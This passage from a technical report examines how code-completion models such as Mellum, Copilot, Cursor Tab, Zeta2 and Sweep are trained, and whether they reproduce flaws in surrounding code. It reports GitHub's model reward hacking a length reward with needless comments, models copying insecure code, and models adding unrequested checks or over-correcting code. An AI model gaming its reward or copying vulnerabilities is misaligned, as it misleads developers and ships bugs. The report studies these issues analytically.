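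The examples also contained code from other files in the project, which Code Engine selected in several ways. The simplest method took files from the same folder that shared the most lines with the current file. Another searched outwards through the folders, cut the nearest files into overlapping windows and kept those most similar to the code around the cursor, using Jaccard similarity as Cody does. Pavlichenko and colleagues mixed these methods so that the model wouldn't depend on any one of them. They don't describe checking the quality of the selected code.

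The correct answer in each of these examples is still whatever the programmer originally wrote in the gap. If C stands for the code from other files, the model is learning to reduce

$$-\log p(M \mid P, S, C)$$

Fine-tuning of this kind uses the same completion term as pretraining, with more context, so it doesn't train the model to write better code than the surrounding code suggests. It could even strengthen quality matching, because files in one project often share authors, and the extra files provide more evidence of how careful those authors are. JetBrains hasn't reported a test of this.

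### Preference tuning against stubs and clutter

After fine-tuning, Mellum still tended to write verbose, hard-to-read code. It sometimes produced valid but useless code, such as a function body that only raises `NotImplementedError`, which marks a Python function as unfinished. In an April 2025 blog post, Pavlichenko and colleagues explained that such placeholders are common in public repositories, so they are valid predictions in training. The team wanted the model to stop making some accurate but unhelpful predictions.

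They used a form of preference tuning called direct preference optimisation (DPO). According to the post, the pairs of completions came from two sources:

- The team took real code and replaced it with a comment, a TODO note or `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. The real code was the better completion.
- Mellum wrote two completions for the same context, one with little randomness in its sampling and one with a lot. Another language model then ranked them.

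According to the later paper, the team sampled outputs at several levels of randomness and used a language model to score them. The team also split long examples into shorter pieces in a preferred style.

JetBrains names the method without printing its loss. In the standard form, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

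- $x$ is the context: the prefix, the suffix and any code from other files.
- $y_w$ is the better completion and $y_l$ the worse one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to completion $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the fine-tuned model from before this stage.
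- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. A larger value keeps it closer.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the context is the unfinished `mean` function, the better completion is the correct loop, and the worse one is `pass`. At the start, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, the difference in the brackets is zero, and the loss is about 0.69. If training then raises the loop's probability from 30% to 45% and lowers `pass`'s from 10% to 2%, the loss falls to about 0.60 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

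The loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two completions, so it can fall even if the loop becomes less likely, as long as the likelihood of `pass` falls proportionally more.

### Whether such tuning would reduce quality matching

The loss contains no term for correctness or for the state of the file, so what it teaches about either depends on the pairs. To teach a model to write good code in a bad file, a developer could build a pair from the file with the faulty `add_up` function, marking the correct loop for `mean` as better and the loop that skips the first number as worse. JetBrains describes no pairs built this way. Some may have arisen by chance, when one of Mellum's outputs copied a nearby bug and the other didn't. But JetBrains hasn't published the judge's instructions, and a judge that favors consistency with the file might mark the output with the copied bug as better.

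Even well-aimed pairs can make a fault rarer without making it depend less on the context. In theory, an ideal model trained with DPO satisfies

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score implied by the preferences. If real code beats a stub by the same margin in every file, the odds of a stub (its probability divided by the probability of anything else) fall by the same factor everywhere.

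Suppose the fine-tuned model writes a stub 5% of the time in a tidy file and 30% of the time in a file full of stubs, and preference tuning divides the odds of a stub by ten in both. The rates fall to about 0.5% and 4%. Stubs are now much rarer in the untidy file, but they are about eight times as likely there as in the tidy file, up from six times. Real training may generalise differently, and a developer could choose preference pairs that reduce stubs more strongly in untidy files.

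Pavlichenko and colleagues report that preference tuning fixed the models' tendency to generate TODO comments and empty statements and to run past the logical stopping point. They don't report how many stubs the models generated before and after tuning, or compare results for files that already contain stubs with results for files that don't.

### What the benchmark scores measure

JetBrains' main test, JetComplete, has models fill gaps in open-source files from projects that JetBrains kept out of the training data. The test covers 15 languages, and JetBrains has published results for eight. The table compares the three multilingual versions of Mellum on JetComplete and on public tests.

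| Test and measure | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetComplete, exact match | 17.64% | 30.36% | 42.65% |
| JetComplete, KK score | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| HumanEval-Infilling, pass@1 | 45.79% | 55.94% | 53.76% |
| SAFIM, pass@1 | 49.62% | 52.86% | 52.17% |
| RepoBench, exact match | 27.51% | 28.53% | 24.43% |
| RepoBench, edit similarity | 67.38 | 65.13 | 57.70 |

Exact match on JetComplete is the share of completions identical to the missing code. The KK score, named after its designers, Karol and Katya, gives partial credit. The software counts lines from the top of the completion, stopping before the first one that isn't similar enough to any line of the missing code, and divides the count by the number of lines in the completion.

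For `mean`, the two-line loop scores 1. If the model adds an unwanted `print(total)`, the score drops to 2/3. If it writes only `for v in values:`, the score is 1 again because its only line matches, although the loop has no body. The KK score therefore favours short completions. Pavlichenko and colleagues point out that exact match rose too, so the tuned models didn't score higher only because they wrote less.

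The KK score is a reasonable guide to what people find useful. When the team rated multi-line completions by hand, the score's agreement with their ratings was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Exact match reached 0.28 and a language-model judge 0.50. If the judge that labelled the preference pairs was about as reliable as this one, a fair number of its labels would have differed from a person's choice.

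Neither measure runs the code. A completion with `total -= v` instead of `total += v` differs from the original by one character, and the KK score might count it as a match, depending on a similarity threshold that the paper doesn't give. If the original code in the gap has a bug, a completion that reproduces it gets the top score on both measures.

Much of the gain on JetComplete probably comes from stopping at the right point. A completion that gets two lines right but continues into the next block fails exact match. When JetBrains tested the open Qwen2.5-Coder models without tuning them, exact match on JetComplete fell from 8.46% at 1.5 billion parameters to 3.16% at 7 billion, while pass@1 on HumanEval-Infilling rose from 24.00% to 63.66%. Pavlichenko and colleagues suspect that the larger models wrote longer suggestions that ran past the end of the block. DeepSeek-Coder-5.7B, also untuned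 by JetBrains, reached an exact match of 39.59%, well above the fine-tuned Mellum, though Mellum had a slightly higher KK score.

JetComplete also leaves out the examples that would best test whether a model matches the quality of the surrounding code. JetBrains first removed gaps that consisted mainly of comments, fixed text, numbers or blank space. It then used a language model to remove subtler low-quality examples, including placeholders, broken code and anti-patterns (common but poor ways of solving a problem). This makes sense when the score depends on resemblance to the original, since matching a bad answer shouldn't raise it. But it means that a high score mostly reflects performance in decent code.

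JetBrains could test whether Mellum's output quality follows that of the surrounding code by keeping the gaps that passed its filters and adding flaws elsewhere in the file. It already balances JetComplete by project age and popularity, but the paper gives no separate scores for these groups. Popularity is also a doubtful sign of code quality, as SantaCoder's developers found when they trained on popular projects.

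### No sign of more correct code

HumanEval-Infilling and SAFIM run the completed programs, so they are better tests of correctness. HumanEval-Infilling removes part of a correct solution to a HumanEval problem, and SAFIM removes blocks, conditions and library calls from a wider range of programs. Fine-tuning raised Mellum's score by 10 points on HumanEval-Infilling and 3 on SAFIM. Preference tuning then lowered both scores slightly. For the versions tuned only on Python, preference tuning raised the HumanEval-Infilling score by only 0.4 points and lowered the SAFIM score by 0.2.

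These results provide no evidence that preference tuning made Mellum's code correct more often. They also can't show how Mellum behaves around flawed code, because HumanEval-Infilling always places the gap in a correct solution.

Pavlichenko and colleagues report no gain from preference tuning on RepoBench, which tests next-line completion in projects with several files. After preference tuning, the multilingual model scored 4.1 points lower than the fine-tuned version on exact match and 7.4 points lower on edit similarity, which measures how close the generated text is to the original.

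Their explanation is that RepoBench scores only the first line, so it doesn't measure improvements in where the model stops, and that some of its contexts exceed Mellum's 8,192-token limit. That might explain why scores didn't rise, but not why they fell, since the fine-tuned version had the same limits. The long contexts don't seem to matter much either. JetBrains' model card for the fine-tuned version, *Mellum-4b-sft-all*, shows that leaving out contexts that are too long raises exact match only from 28.23% to 28.70% in Python and from 28.67% to 30.23% in Java.

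Preference tuning may have moved Mellum away from what programmers usually write and towards what the judge rated highly, which would lower any score based on resemblance to the original code. This is possible because the DPO loss can fall while the original code becomes less likely. On JetComplete, Mellum could have hidden this effect by getting better at stopping in the right place. Exact match rose by 12 points, while chrF++, a measure of overlapping text, fell slightly from 74.22 to 73.64.

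If tuning had weakened the model's imitation of careless authors, its output would also be expected to move away from ordinary code. But a model that had only become worse at predicting the next line would get the same RepoBench scores.

### What users accepted

JetBrains also measured Mellum in its editors, using production models with slightly less pretraining than the open versions. It compared Mellum, which runs in the cloud, with its local completion feature, whose models are about 40 times smaller. The main measure was the share of all characters in the editor that came from any kind of completion, including the editor's built-in suggestions.

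That share was higher with cloud completion than with local completion in all nine languages or language groups, by 7 to 14 percentage points. In Python it was 39%, compared with 25%. The acceptance rate was higher with cloud completion in five of the nine, including Python (34% compared with 26%), the same for Java and Rust, and lower for PHP and Go.

The two products differ in model size, training and context, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Acceptance also doesn't show that code is correct. A programmer with a bug in one function might accept the same bug in the next because it looks like the existing code.

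JetBrains' *Mellum-4b-dpo-all*, the model card for the preference-tuned version, describes the training as based on "code-quality preferences" and aimed at readable, useful code. It also warns users not to assume that suggestions are secure or free of vulnerabilities, and says the output will probably resemble the style of open-source repositories. The card for the fine-tuned version carries identical warnings. The warnings aren't measurements, but JetBrains doesn't claim that preference tuning improved security.

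### Mellum 2 and the model in today's editors

JetBrains suggests using Mellum 2, the general-purpose successor to Mellum, for coding features that need fast responses, and for directing requests to other models, summarising retrieved documents and carrying out parts of an agent's work.

The model's pretraining still includes fill-in-the-middle examples. Kojic and colleagues applied this format to 50% of documents in the first phase and 10% in the second, when they introduced more curated material. In the last phase they returned to 50%, but only for source code. Half of the examples used prefix-suffix-middle order and half used suffix-prefix-middle. While extending the model's context to 131,072 tokens, they added fill-in-the-middle examples that included related files from the same project, as they had for the first Mellum.

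The training data changed more for Mellum 2. Kojic and colleagues checked, among other things, whether code files could be parsed, and added synthetic examples of code review and rewriting. Unaltered source files from public repositories supplied about 958 billion of the 10.65 trillion training tokens. Based on the published proportions, that is roughly a quarter of all the code in the training data. Much of the other code came from web pages and synthetic or derived datasets. It is unknown whether this mix weakened the model's tendency to match the quality of the surrounding code.

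Post-training moved Mellum 2 further from inline completion. The fine-tuning data consisted of conversations, coding requests, tool use and agents' work on whole projects. In the reinforcement learning that followed, some coding tasks came with tests, and the reward was the share of tests the model's code passed. These tasks included debugging and making code more secure. Such a reward could train a model to write correct code even when the surrounding code is flawed, but only if the tasks included flawed surrounding code.

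The published evaluation includes no gap-filling test, so it doesn't show whether any of this carried over to completion. One reason for doubt is the result on a conversational benchmark that measures how often a model notices a false premise in a question. The version for direct answers scored 24% after fine-tuning and 18% after reinforcement learning, while two Qwen3.5 models scored 57% and 61%. Kojic and colleagues suggest that their training leans towards compliance. Accepting a user's false premise is different from copying flawed code, but both involve taking the input as given.

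It is unclear which model now generates the ghost text in JetBrains editors. In October 2025, JetBrains' help page *Code completion* said that cloud completion used Mellum and promised code that matches the user's style and naming. JetBrains' *Next Edit Suggestions Now Generally Available* (December 2025) still named Mellum as the model for cloud completion. The 2026.2 edition of *Code completion* opens with the same promise but no longer follows it with the sentence naming Mellum.

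The Mellum 2 technical report describes the 4-billion-parameter model as "previously deployed" in JetBrains editors and the new one as "meant to be deployed" there, which suggests a change but doesn't confirm one. JetBrains' *Supported models*, a help page dated October 5, 2026, lists neither Mellum nor Mellum 2, but this isn't strong evidence that both are gone, because the page covers AI Assistant in general and doesn't discuss completion separately. JetBrains' 2026.1 instructions for companies that run the service on their own machines use a package called "mellum-all-enterprise". Its version number is from 2025, so it probably contains the older model.

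Researchers can still test the tuned 4-billion-parameter model directly. According to JetBrains' *What's New with Mellum* (2025), users can also run a copy on their own computer and connect it to AI Assistant for completion. An experiment with that setup would test a known model inside a real editor, though the cloud service might give different suggestions in the same file.

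## What GitHub, Cursor and other vendors disclose about training

GitHub and Cursor, unlike JetBrains, keep their completion models closed, but both have written about how they train them. Zed, which makes a code editor, and Sweep, which makes an autocomplete tool for JetBrains editors, have published models and described how they trained them.

None of these accounts compares suggestions in well-written files with suggestions in poorly written ones, but they do describe what each vendor rewards in training. Some rewards favour suggestions that resemble the surrounding code, while others favour code that works, whether or not it resembles the code around it.

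### GitHub's completion model in 2025

GitHub (2023) described the language model in Copilot as "just a document completion model". Much of the skill was in writing a prompt whose likely continuation would help the programmer. By October 2025, when it published *The road to better completions*, GitHub had added three stages of training.

GitHub began by mid-training its completion model on public and internal code from nearly 10 million repositories in more than 600 programming languages. It removed duplicates and selected modern, idiomatic code, partly to train the model on recent versions of APIs. If the selection also removed careless code, the model would match the quality of the surrounding code somewhat less, but GitHub doesn't explain how it chose the code.

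For supervised fine-tuning, GitHub used synthetic gap-filling examples to teach the model to insert part of a line, a whole line or a block without repeating the prefix or overwriting the suffix. The examples also taught it to follow the file's indentation, imports and documentation style.

Reinforcement learning came last, with rewards under three headings:

- Quality means "syntax-valid, compilable code that follows project style".
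- Relevance means staying on task and respecting "surrounding context and the file's intent".
- Helpfulness means saving the programmer effort and preferring modern APIs.

GitHub doesn't explain how it calculates or weights these rewards. It evaluates trained models by having a separate language model score their suggestions under the same three headings, so it may use a similar model to calculate the rewards during training.

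GitHub doesn't name the starting model in this post either. Its August announcement named GPT-4.1. *GPT-4.1 Copilot code completion model* (2025) described an October update that made the model better at inferring a programmer's intent from the code. The three stages probably apply to the same line of models.

### Rewards for fitting in and rewards for working code

Suppose the model is filling the gap in `mean`, and the faulty `add_up` function is in the same file. Here are three loops it might write:

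| Loop in `mean` | Compiles | Resembles `add_up` | Gives the right average |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for v in values:`, adding `v` | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| `for i in range(len(values)):`, adding `values[i]` | Yes | Closely | Yes |
| `for i in range(1, len(values)):`, adding `values[i]` | Yes | Exactly | No |

A reward for code that compiles is the same for all three. A reward for project style is higher for the two loops that count positions, and a judge that scores similarity might rate the faulty one slightly higher because it matches `add_up` exactly. In this file, rewarding project style would strengthen quality matching.

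A reward for passing a test of `mean` would separate the faulty loop from the other two. Combined with the style reward, it would favour `range(len(values))`, which follows the project's style without repeating its bug. Style and correctness don't have to conflict, but the training needs a signal that distinguishes them.

Sometimes a project's style is faulty. If none of its functions checks whether a file exists before opening it, a suggestion that includes the check is safer but inconsistent with the surrounding code. A judge that rewards consistency could score that suggestion lower, and a test would help only if it covered the case where the file is missing. GitHub names no security criterion, and a database query that includes a visitor's unchecked text can still compile, follow the project's style and do what the programmer asked.

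The reward for compilable code also catches different errors in different languages. A Java compiler rejects an undefined name, but Python normally reports one only when the program reaches that line, so compiling the code would miss it. The study by Ding and colleagues found undefined names in completions far more often when the context already contained one.

When GitHub evaluates models, it accepts their suggestions in repositories with strong test coverage, builds the projects and measures how many tests pass. This is better evidence of correctness than style scores, but projects with thorough tests are probably better maintained than most, so the results may not apply to messy files.

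In October 2025, GitHub listed build and test success among the rewards it was still refining. Such a reward could weaken the model's tendency to match the quality of the surrounding code if the training included projects with flawed code and reliable tests. But if the tests depended on the flaw, as they might in a project that works around the bug in `add_up`, the reward would favor code that keeps the flaw.

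In 2024, GitHub also opened a limited beta in which companies could fine-tune Copilot on their own repositories to make its suggestions match their code more closely. They could choose to include their developers' prompts and Copilot's responses in the training data. GitHub advised them to select the repositories that best reflected their coding standards. A model fine-tuned on careless code might reproduce its flaws even in a clean file.

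### The model that wrote too many comments

An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning favoured longer completions too strongly, and the model learned to add needless comments. Comments don't stop code from compiling, and they can make a suggestion look more substantial. GitHub calls this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what its designers intended. GitHub then limited comments and penalised unnecessary ones.

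A reward for respecting context could have a similar loophole, because a model might earn it by adapting nearby lines that don't suit the task. GitHub's judge checks for duplicated code when it evaluates models, but it might miss a copied loop with new variable names. GitHub doesn't report seeing this.

GitHub designed the original Copilot to maximise its acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters remain in the programmer's code. GitHub reports that the new model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

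### Suggestions that can change existing code

GitHub first trained its next-edit model on internal pull requests, which are proposed changes that other programmers review before adding them to a project. The model avoided unfinished code, tended not to change the line a programmer was typing and often suggested nothing. GitHub reported in November 2025 that it performed worse than an ordinary language model without this training.

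GitHub fine-tuned the model on editing sessions recorded from internal volunteers because pull requests show only the finished change. They leave out abandoned attempts and the order of the edits, and they contain almost no examples where the right decision is to leave the code alone. A smaller set of high-quality sessions worked better than a larger, less carefully selected one.

Finished files show only how careless code continues, while editing sessions also show what programmers do after writing a bug, which may be to fix it. A model that predicts the next edit can learn these corrections, but only for mistakes that programmers notice.

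GitHub later added reinforcement learning, in which a large reasoning model grades each suggested edit for correctness and for how easy the displayed change is to read. GitHub regularly reviews the outputs and revises the grading criteria.

The grader can score an edit without data on what the programmer did next, so training can reward a good edit even when the programmer would have left the bug in place. Training a model to predict the programmer's own code can't do this. How much it helps depends on grading criteria that GitHub hasn't published. The model could learn to fix a nearby bug if the criteria emphasise correctness, but it might leave the bug alone if they emphasise the programmer's apparent intent.

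Code completion models sometimes produce bad completions because they have to leave a faulty line in place. A next-edit model avoids this because it can edit existing code. For example, if the function `mean` starts `total` at 1.0, the model can suggest changing it to 0.0.

In the 2023 planted-bug experiment, most of CodeGen-2B's losses on buggy-HumanEval came from leaving the bug unchanged, so a model that reliably found and fixed the reversed operator might avoid those losses. The tutorial *Examine GitHub Copilot's code completion features* lists incorrect comparison operators among the mistakes that next-edit suggestions can correct, but gives no success rate.

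The surrounding code still influences a model that can edit. A next-edit model could also suggest changing a correct loop in `mean` to match the different one in `add_up`. An insertion-only model can't damage existing lines this way, though it can still add bad ones.

### Where the next edit should go

*Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a separate Copilot model that chooses where in a file to make the next edit. The existing next-edit model then writes the change. GitHub and Microsoft trained the location model by replaying recorded sessions and turning each cursor movement into a training example.

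The first version jumped to other lines too often because its training data had far fewer examples of staying on the current line than of jumping elsewhere. Adding more examples of staying helped. In a user test, long-distance suggestions increased the amount of code written through next edits by 23%, but users rejected them more often than nearby suggestions.

The team then used reinforcement learning to reward predictions close to where the programmer's cursor eventually went and penalise unnecessary jumps. According to Duvvur and colleagues, this increased the amount of code written through next edits and reduced rejections.

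That reward suits changes such as renaming a function, where the programmer has to visit every place that uses it. It is less suited to finding hidden bugs. If a programmer doesn't notice the fault in `add_up` and keeps working on `mean`, a jump to `add_up` would count as a mistake even though it would lead to a useful correction. The fault might therefore remain even if the editing model could fix it.

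### Cursor's reward for accepted suggestions

Cursor records whether programmers accept suggestions from its Tab model and uses the results to train it with reinforcement learning, according to Jain. The model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day.

Suppose an accepted suggestion earns a reward of $a$, a rejected one earns $-b$, and showing nothing earns zero, where $a$ and $b$ are positive. If the probability of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

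$$ap - b(1-p) = (a+b)p - b$$

Showing it is better than staying silent when this is greater than zero:

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

In Jain's example, the reward for an accepted suggestion, $a$, is 0.75 and the penalty for a rejected one, $b$, is 0.25, so the model should show a suggestion when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Raising the penalty to 0.75 would raise the threshold to 50%, while doubling both original numbers would leave it at 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump elsewhere and suggest more changes.

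The same formula also applies to choosing between two suggestions. If their acceptance probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, their expected rewards differ by $(a+b)(p_1-p_2)$, so the suggestion that the programmer is more likely to accept has the higher expected reward. Correctness matters only if it affects the probability of acceptance.

Cursor adjusts the model with a method called policy gradient. In simplified form, the direction of the adjustment is

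$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s)\,R(s,y)\right]$$

Here, $s$ is the state of the code, $y$ is the model's suggestion or its decision to show nothing, and $R$ is the reward. The model, with weights $\theta$, chooses $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid s)$. The average reward is $J$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many requests. Training makes a choice more likely in similar code if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative.

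The calculation requires choices made by the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect more of its choices. In September 2025, one round took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. For example, if users had accepted 30 of 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would have made 79, and users would have accepted 38.4% of those, or about 30. Rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

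The number of accepted suggestions barely changes in this calculation, whatever the original acceptance rate. The clearest improvement was that Cursor interrupted programmers less often. The model may also have written better code, but these two figures don't show whether it did.

GitHub's figures for next-edit suggestions look similar. The table combines GitHub's published changes in how often the editor showed suggestions and how often users accepted them. The last column is valid only if the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

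| Release in 2025 | Rate of showing suggestions | Acceptance rate | Calculated change in accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April release gave programmers many more suggestions they wanted. The May and November releases mainly reduced unwanted suggestions, which is useful in an editor but isn't evidence that the suggested code was more correct.

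### What acceptance can teach about correctness

Programmers can often spot and reject a suggestion that calls the wrong function, leaves a bracket open or changes something they wanted to keep. Training on which suggestions they accept or reject can teach a model to avoid these errors. This data also has an advantage over most benchmarks because it comes from real files, including messy ones.

The signal is weaker for mistakes that programmers overlook. Let $q$ be the probability that a suggestion is correct, $\alpha$ the share of correct suggestions that users accept, and $\beta$ the share of incorrect suggestions they accept. The overall chance of acceptance is

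$$p = q\alpha + (1-q)\beta$$

Suppose programmers accept 50% of correct loops and 10% of faulty ones. With Jain's 25% acceptance threshold, the model should show a loop only if the chance that it is correct exceeds 37.5%. Replacing faulty loops with correct ones would raise their acceptance rate from 10% to 50%, so the reward favors a model that writes correct loops more often.

Now suppose the file contains the faulty `add_up`. The same mistake in `mean` looks familiar, and programmers accept it 30% of the time. The model should then show the loop even if it is certain to be wrong, because 30% is above the threshold. Switching to the correct loop would still raise the acceptance rate, but by only 20 percentage points.

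If programmers came to prefer the familiar but faulty loop, it would earn the higher reward. These percentages are invented, and Cursor hasn't reported how acceptance of faulty code varies with the quality of a file. But if people are more likely to overlook a mistake that resembles existing code, acceptance is the least reliable sign of correctness in the files where the model is most likely to match the quality of the surrounding code.

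A vendor can track what happens to a suggestion after a programmer presses Tab. GitHub's count of retained characters excludes code that the programmer accepts and soon deletes. Sweep records about 30 seconds of editing after a suggestion appears. Both measures reflect mistakes that become obvious as the programmer continues to type.

Many bugs, like the historical ones in the study by Jesse and colleagues, surface long after the code is written. Most such code would have looked successful in a short record of later edits.

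How often users accept suggestions can influence which model a vendor releases, even when acceptance isn't the training reward. GitHub tested nearly thirty next-edit models in the summer of 2025 and released none, because none was strong enough to replace the May version. Its tests with users measure how often they accept or hide suggestions, as well as speed. A model that fixed more hidden bugs but appealed less to users could fail these tests.

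### Strong models that corrected too much

Zed's experience shows why a vendor might not want a completion model to clean up all the code it's given. *How We Developed Zeta2* describes a model that rewrites a section of code around the cursor instead of filling a gap. The model receives the code, the programmer's recent edits and relevant definitions from elsewhere in the project.

Zed trained Zeta2 by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The company collected starting points only from open-source projects, from users who had opted in. It then trained Zeta2 on what Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted from each starting point, rather than on what the users wrote next.

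Before this, Zed had tried to create training examples from commits on GitHub. The examples were too clean, even after a language model reconstructed a possible sequence of edits. Like GitHub's pull requests, they lacked the typos, second thoughts and corrections that occur when people write code.

In principle, distillation can weaken a model's tendency to match the quality of the surrounding code. Zeta2 is trained to match Claude's predictions rather than what a careless programmer would have written. If Claude writes a correct loop beside a faulty function, Zeta2 learns to do the same, but it also learns to copy the fault if Claude does. In the coding-agent experiments by Sun and colleagues, capable, heavily post-trained models also copied insecure code from their surroundings.

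Zed had almost the opposite problem, because Claude kept tidying messy code throughout the section and removing what looked like typos. The small model trained on Claude's outputs learned to delete new names that a programmer had only begun to type. Zed had to rewrite its instructions so that Claude treated the programmer's latest edits as intentional and continued from them. *How We Built Zeta2* (Kunkle, 2026) also describes repairing some of Claude's outputs before using them.

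Zed's instruction to trust recent edits is the clearest example of a vendor deliberately reducing a model's tendency to correct code. The corrections were harmful because unfinished code can look like a mistake. But the instruction could also make the model build on a real bug that the programmer had just typed. Zed doesn't report separate results for bugs and unfinished code.

Zed trained Zeta2 on nearly 100,000 examples, up from about 500 hand-selected ones for the first Zeta, according to its *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* (March 2026). Zeta2's acceptance rate was 30% better. Zed was still testing direct preference optimisation for later versions at the time, although *Edit Prediction*, the model card for the first Zeta, already linked to scripts for that method and for supervised fine-tuning.

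By May, Zed had replaced its default model, Zeta2, with a version that repeats less unchanged code. Zed's *Zeta2.1* reports that the average response shrank from about 270 tokens to 90. The acceptance rate rose by only 0.51% and explicit rejections fell by 4.10%, so the change mainly made suggestions faster and cheaper.

Sweep found a related problem with overly cautious code. Around autumn 2025, it trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Sweep Next-Edit v2 from Qwen2.5-Coder. Sweep used several signals in the last stage of training:

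- The model loses points if its suggestion would leave the file with a syntax error.
- It also loses points if the programmer has already typed the same code and undone it.
- Claude Opus 4.5 ranks several suggestions, and the model gains by matching the ranking.
- The programmer's edits over the next 30 seconds show which suggestions matched the code they kept and which they rewrote.

The syntax check is weaker than GitHub's reward for code that compiles, because code can follow a language's grammar and still use an undefined name. Claude's ranking can take more into account. Sweep gives the example of choosing, from several valid arguments to a function, the one the programmer probably intends.

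The programmers' edits had a different effect. According to Sweep, strong models at the time tended to add unrequested checks. In Python, they might write `settings.get("timeout")` instead of `settings["timeout"]`. If the setting is missing, the first returns an empty value and the program continues, while the second stops with an error.

Users disliked the extra caution, and training on their behaviour raised the acceptance rate by about 2%. The change may also have improved some programs, because an immediate error is often better than an empty value that causes problems later. But carelessly written code could need a check that the programmer didn't ask for. Training on what users keep makes the model more like its users, including those who leave out necessary checks.

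Sweep's earlier training data was closer to ordinary completion. *Building next-edit autocomplete for JetBrains* describes about 80,000 gap-filling examples from 400 recent open-source repositories. To make these, Sweep removed complete units of syntax that programmers had recently changed. For next-edit examples, it asked a larger language model to make small related changes to the same projects. A model trained on this mixture learns partly from the programmers' original code and partly from the larger model's choices.

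Because Zeta2 and Sweep's model are open, researchers could compare each with the model it was tuned from by putting the same flaw in a file and measuring how much it affects each model's output. The two versions would need prompts in different formats, since one fills a gap and the other rewrites a section. The result would apply only to the models tested, not to every suggestion in the same editor. Zed, for example, also lets users choose Mercury Coder, which Zed's *Choose Your Edit Prediction Provider* describes as a diffusion model.

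### The disclosures compared

GitHub retired GPT-4.1 from Copilot in June 2026, and in September the VS Code team announced that a single model now handles completions, next edits and long-distance suggestions. GitHub's 2025 posts therefore describe earlier models. Using one model also weakens the distinction between a completion model that can only insert code and a next-edit model that can repair it, so a test of Copilot needs to record the date and the kind of suggestion.

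The table compares those earlier Copilot models with the other vendors' models. Its last column lists important details that the vendors leave out when they describe training.

| Product and date | Size | Starting model | FIM | Fine-tuning | Preference or reward signal | Stated correctness or security aim | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot completions, Aug–Oct 2025 | Not stated | GPT-4.1 | Yes | Synthetic gap-filling examples | Quality, relevance and helpfulness | Code that compiles; no security criterion | How GitHub calculates and weights the rewards |
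| Copilot next edits, Nov 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; edits existing code | Recorded editing sessions, data from larger models | Grades from a reasoning model | Correct edits; no security criterion | The grading criteria |
| Copilot edit locations, Feb 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | No; predicts a location | Recorded cursor movements | Match with the programmer's later cursor position | Accurate location only | The exact reward |
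| Cursor Tab, Sept 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Users' acceptances and rejections | Fewer unwanted suggestions | The full reward formula |
| Zed Zeta2, Mar–Apr 2026 | 8 billion | Seed-Coder-8B | No; rewrites a section | Nearly 100,000 predictions from a larger model | None described for the released model; preference tuning in testing | Edits that users would expect | The training examples |
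| Sweep Next-Edit v2, trained about autumn 2025 | 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Coder | In earlier training data | Gap-filling examples and synthetic edits | Syntax, undone edits, a model's rankings and users' later edits | Code without syntax errors | The weights of the rewards |
| JetBrains Mellum, Oct 2025 | 4 billion | None; JetBrains trained it from scratch | Yes | Realistic gaps with code from other files | Preference pairs, some ranked by a language model | Readable, useful code; no promise of security | The judge's instructions |

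## Tests of shipped completion products

In August 2021, two months after GitHub released a preview of Copilot, researchers at New York University and the University of Calgary tested how often its suggestions were insecure. For one task, they also varied the code above the cursor. None of Copilot's distinct suggestions were vulnerable when they added a safe function there, but nearly all were when they added a vulnerable one. This is direct evidence that a shipped product's output followed the quality of the surrounding code, although it comes from a single task and a model that GitHub replaced long ago.

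Most other outside tests measured the quality of a product's suggestions without comparing better and worse surrounding code. They can show that a product writes flawed code, but not that flaws in the surrounding code caused it.

### Eighty-nine unfinished programs

For *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues wrote 89 short, unfinished programs in Python, C and Verilog, a hardware design language. Each gave Copilot an opportunity to introduce a particular weakness from the lists of security flaws kept by the organisation MITRE. No program had that weakness at the start, so if the finished version had it, Copilot had introduced it.

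The team asked for up to 25 suggestions per program and discarded duplicates and code that wouldn't compile. They checked the remaining 1,689 completed programs with CodeQL, GitHub's code-scanning tool, or by hand, and found that about 40% were vulnerable. In the main set of tasks, 50% of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs were vulnerable.

The researchers chose tasks where an obvious solution could be unsafe, so the 40% figure doesn't describe everyday use. They also checked each program for only one weakness and didn't check whether the code worked, so a function that deleted the wrong records could still count as safe. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026), a review of 126 studies, still cites the figure alongside later work.

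### Safe and unsafe code above the cursor

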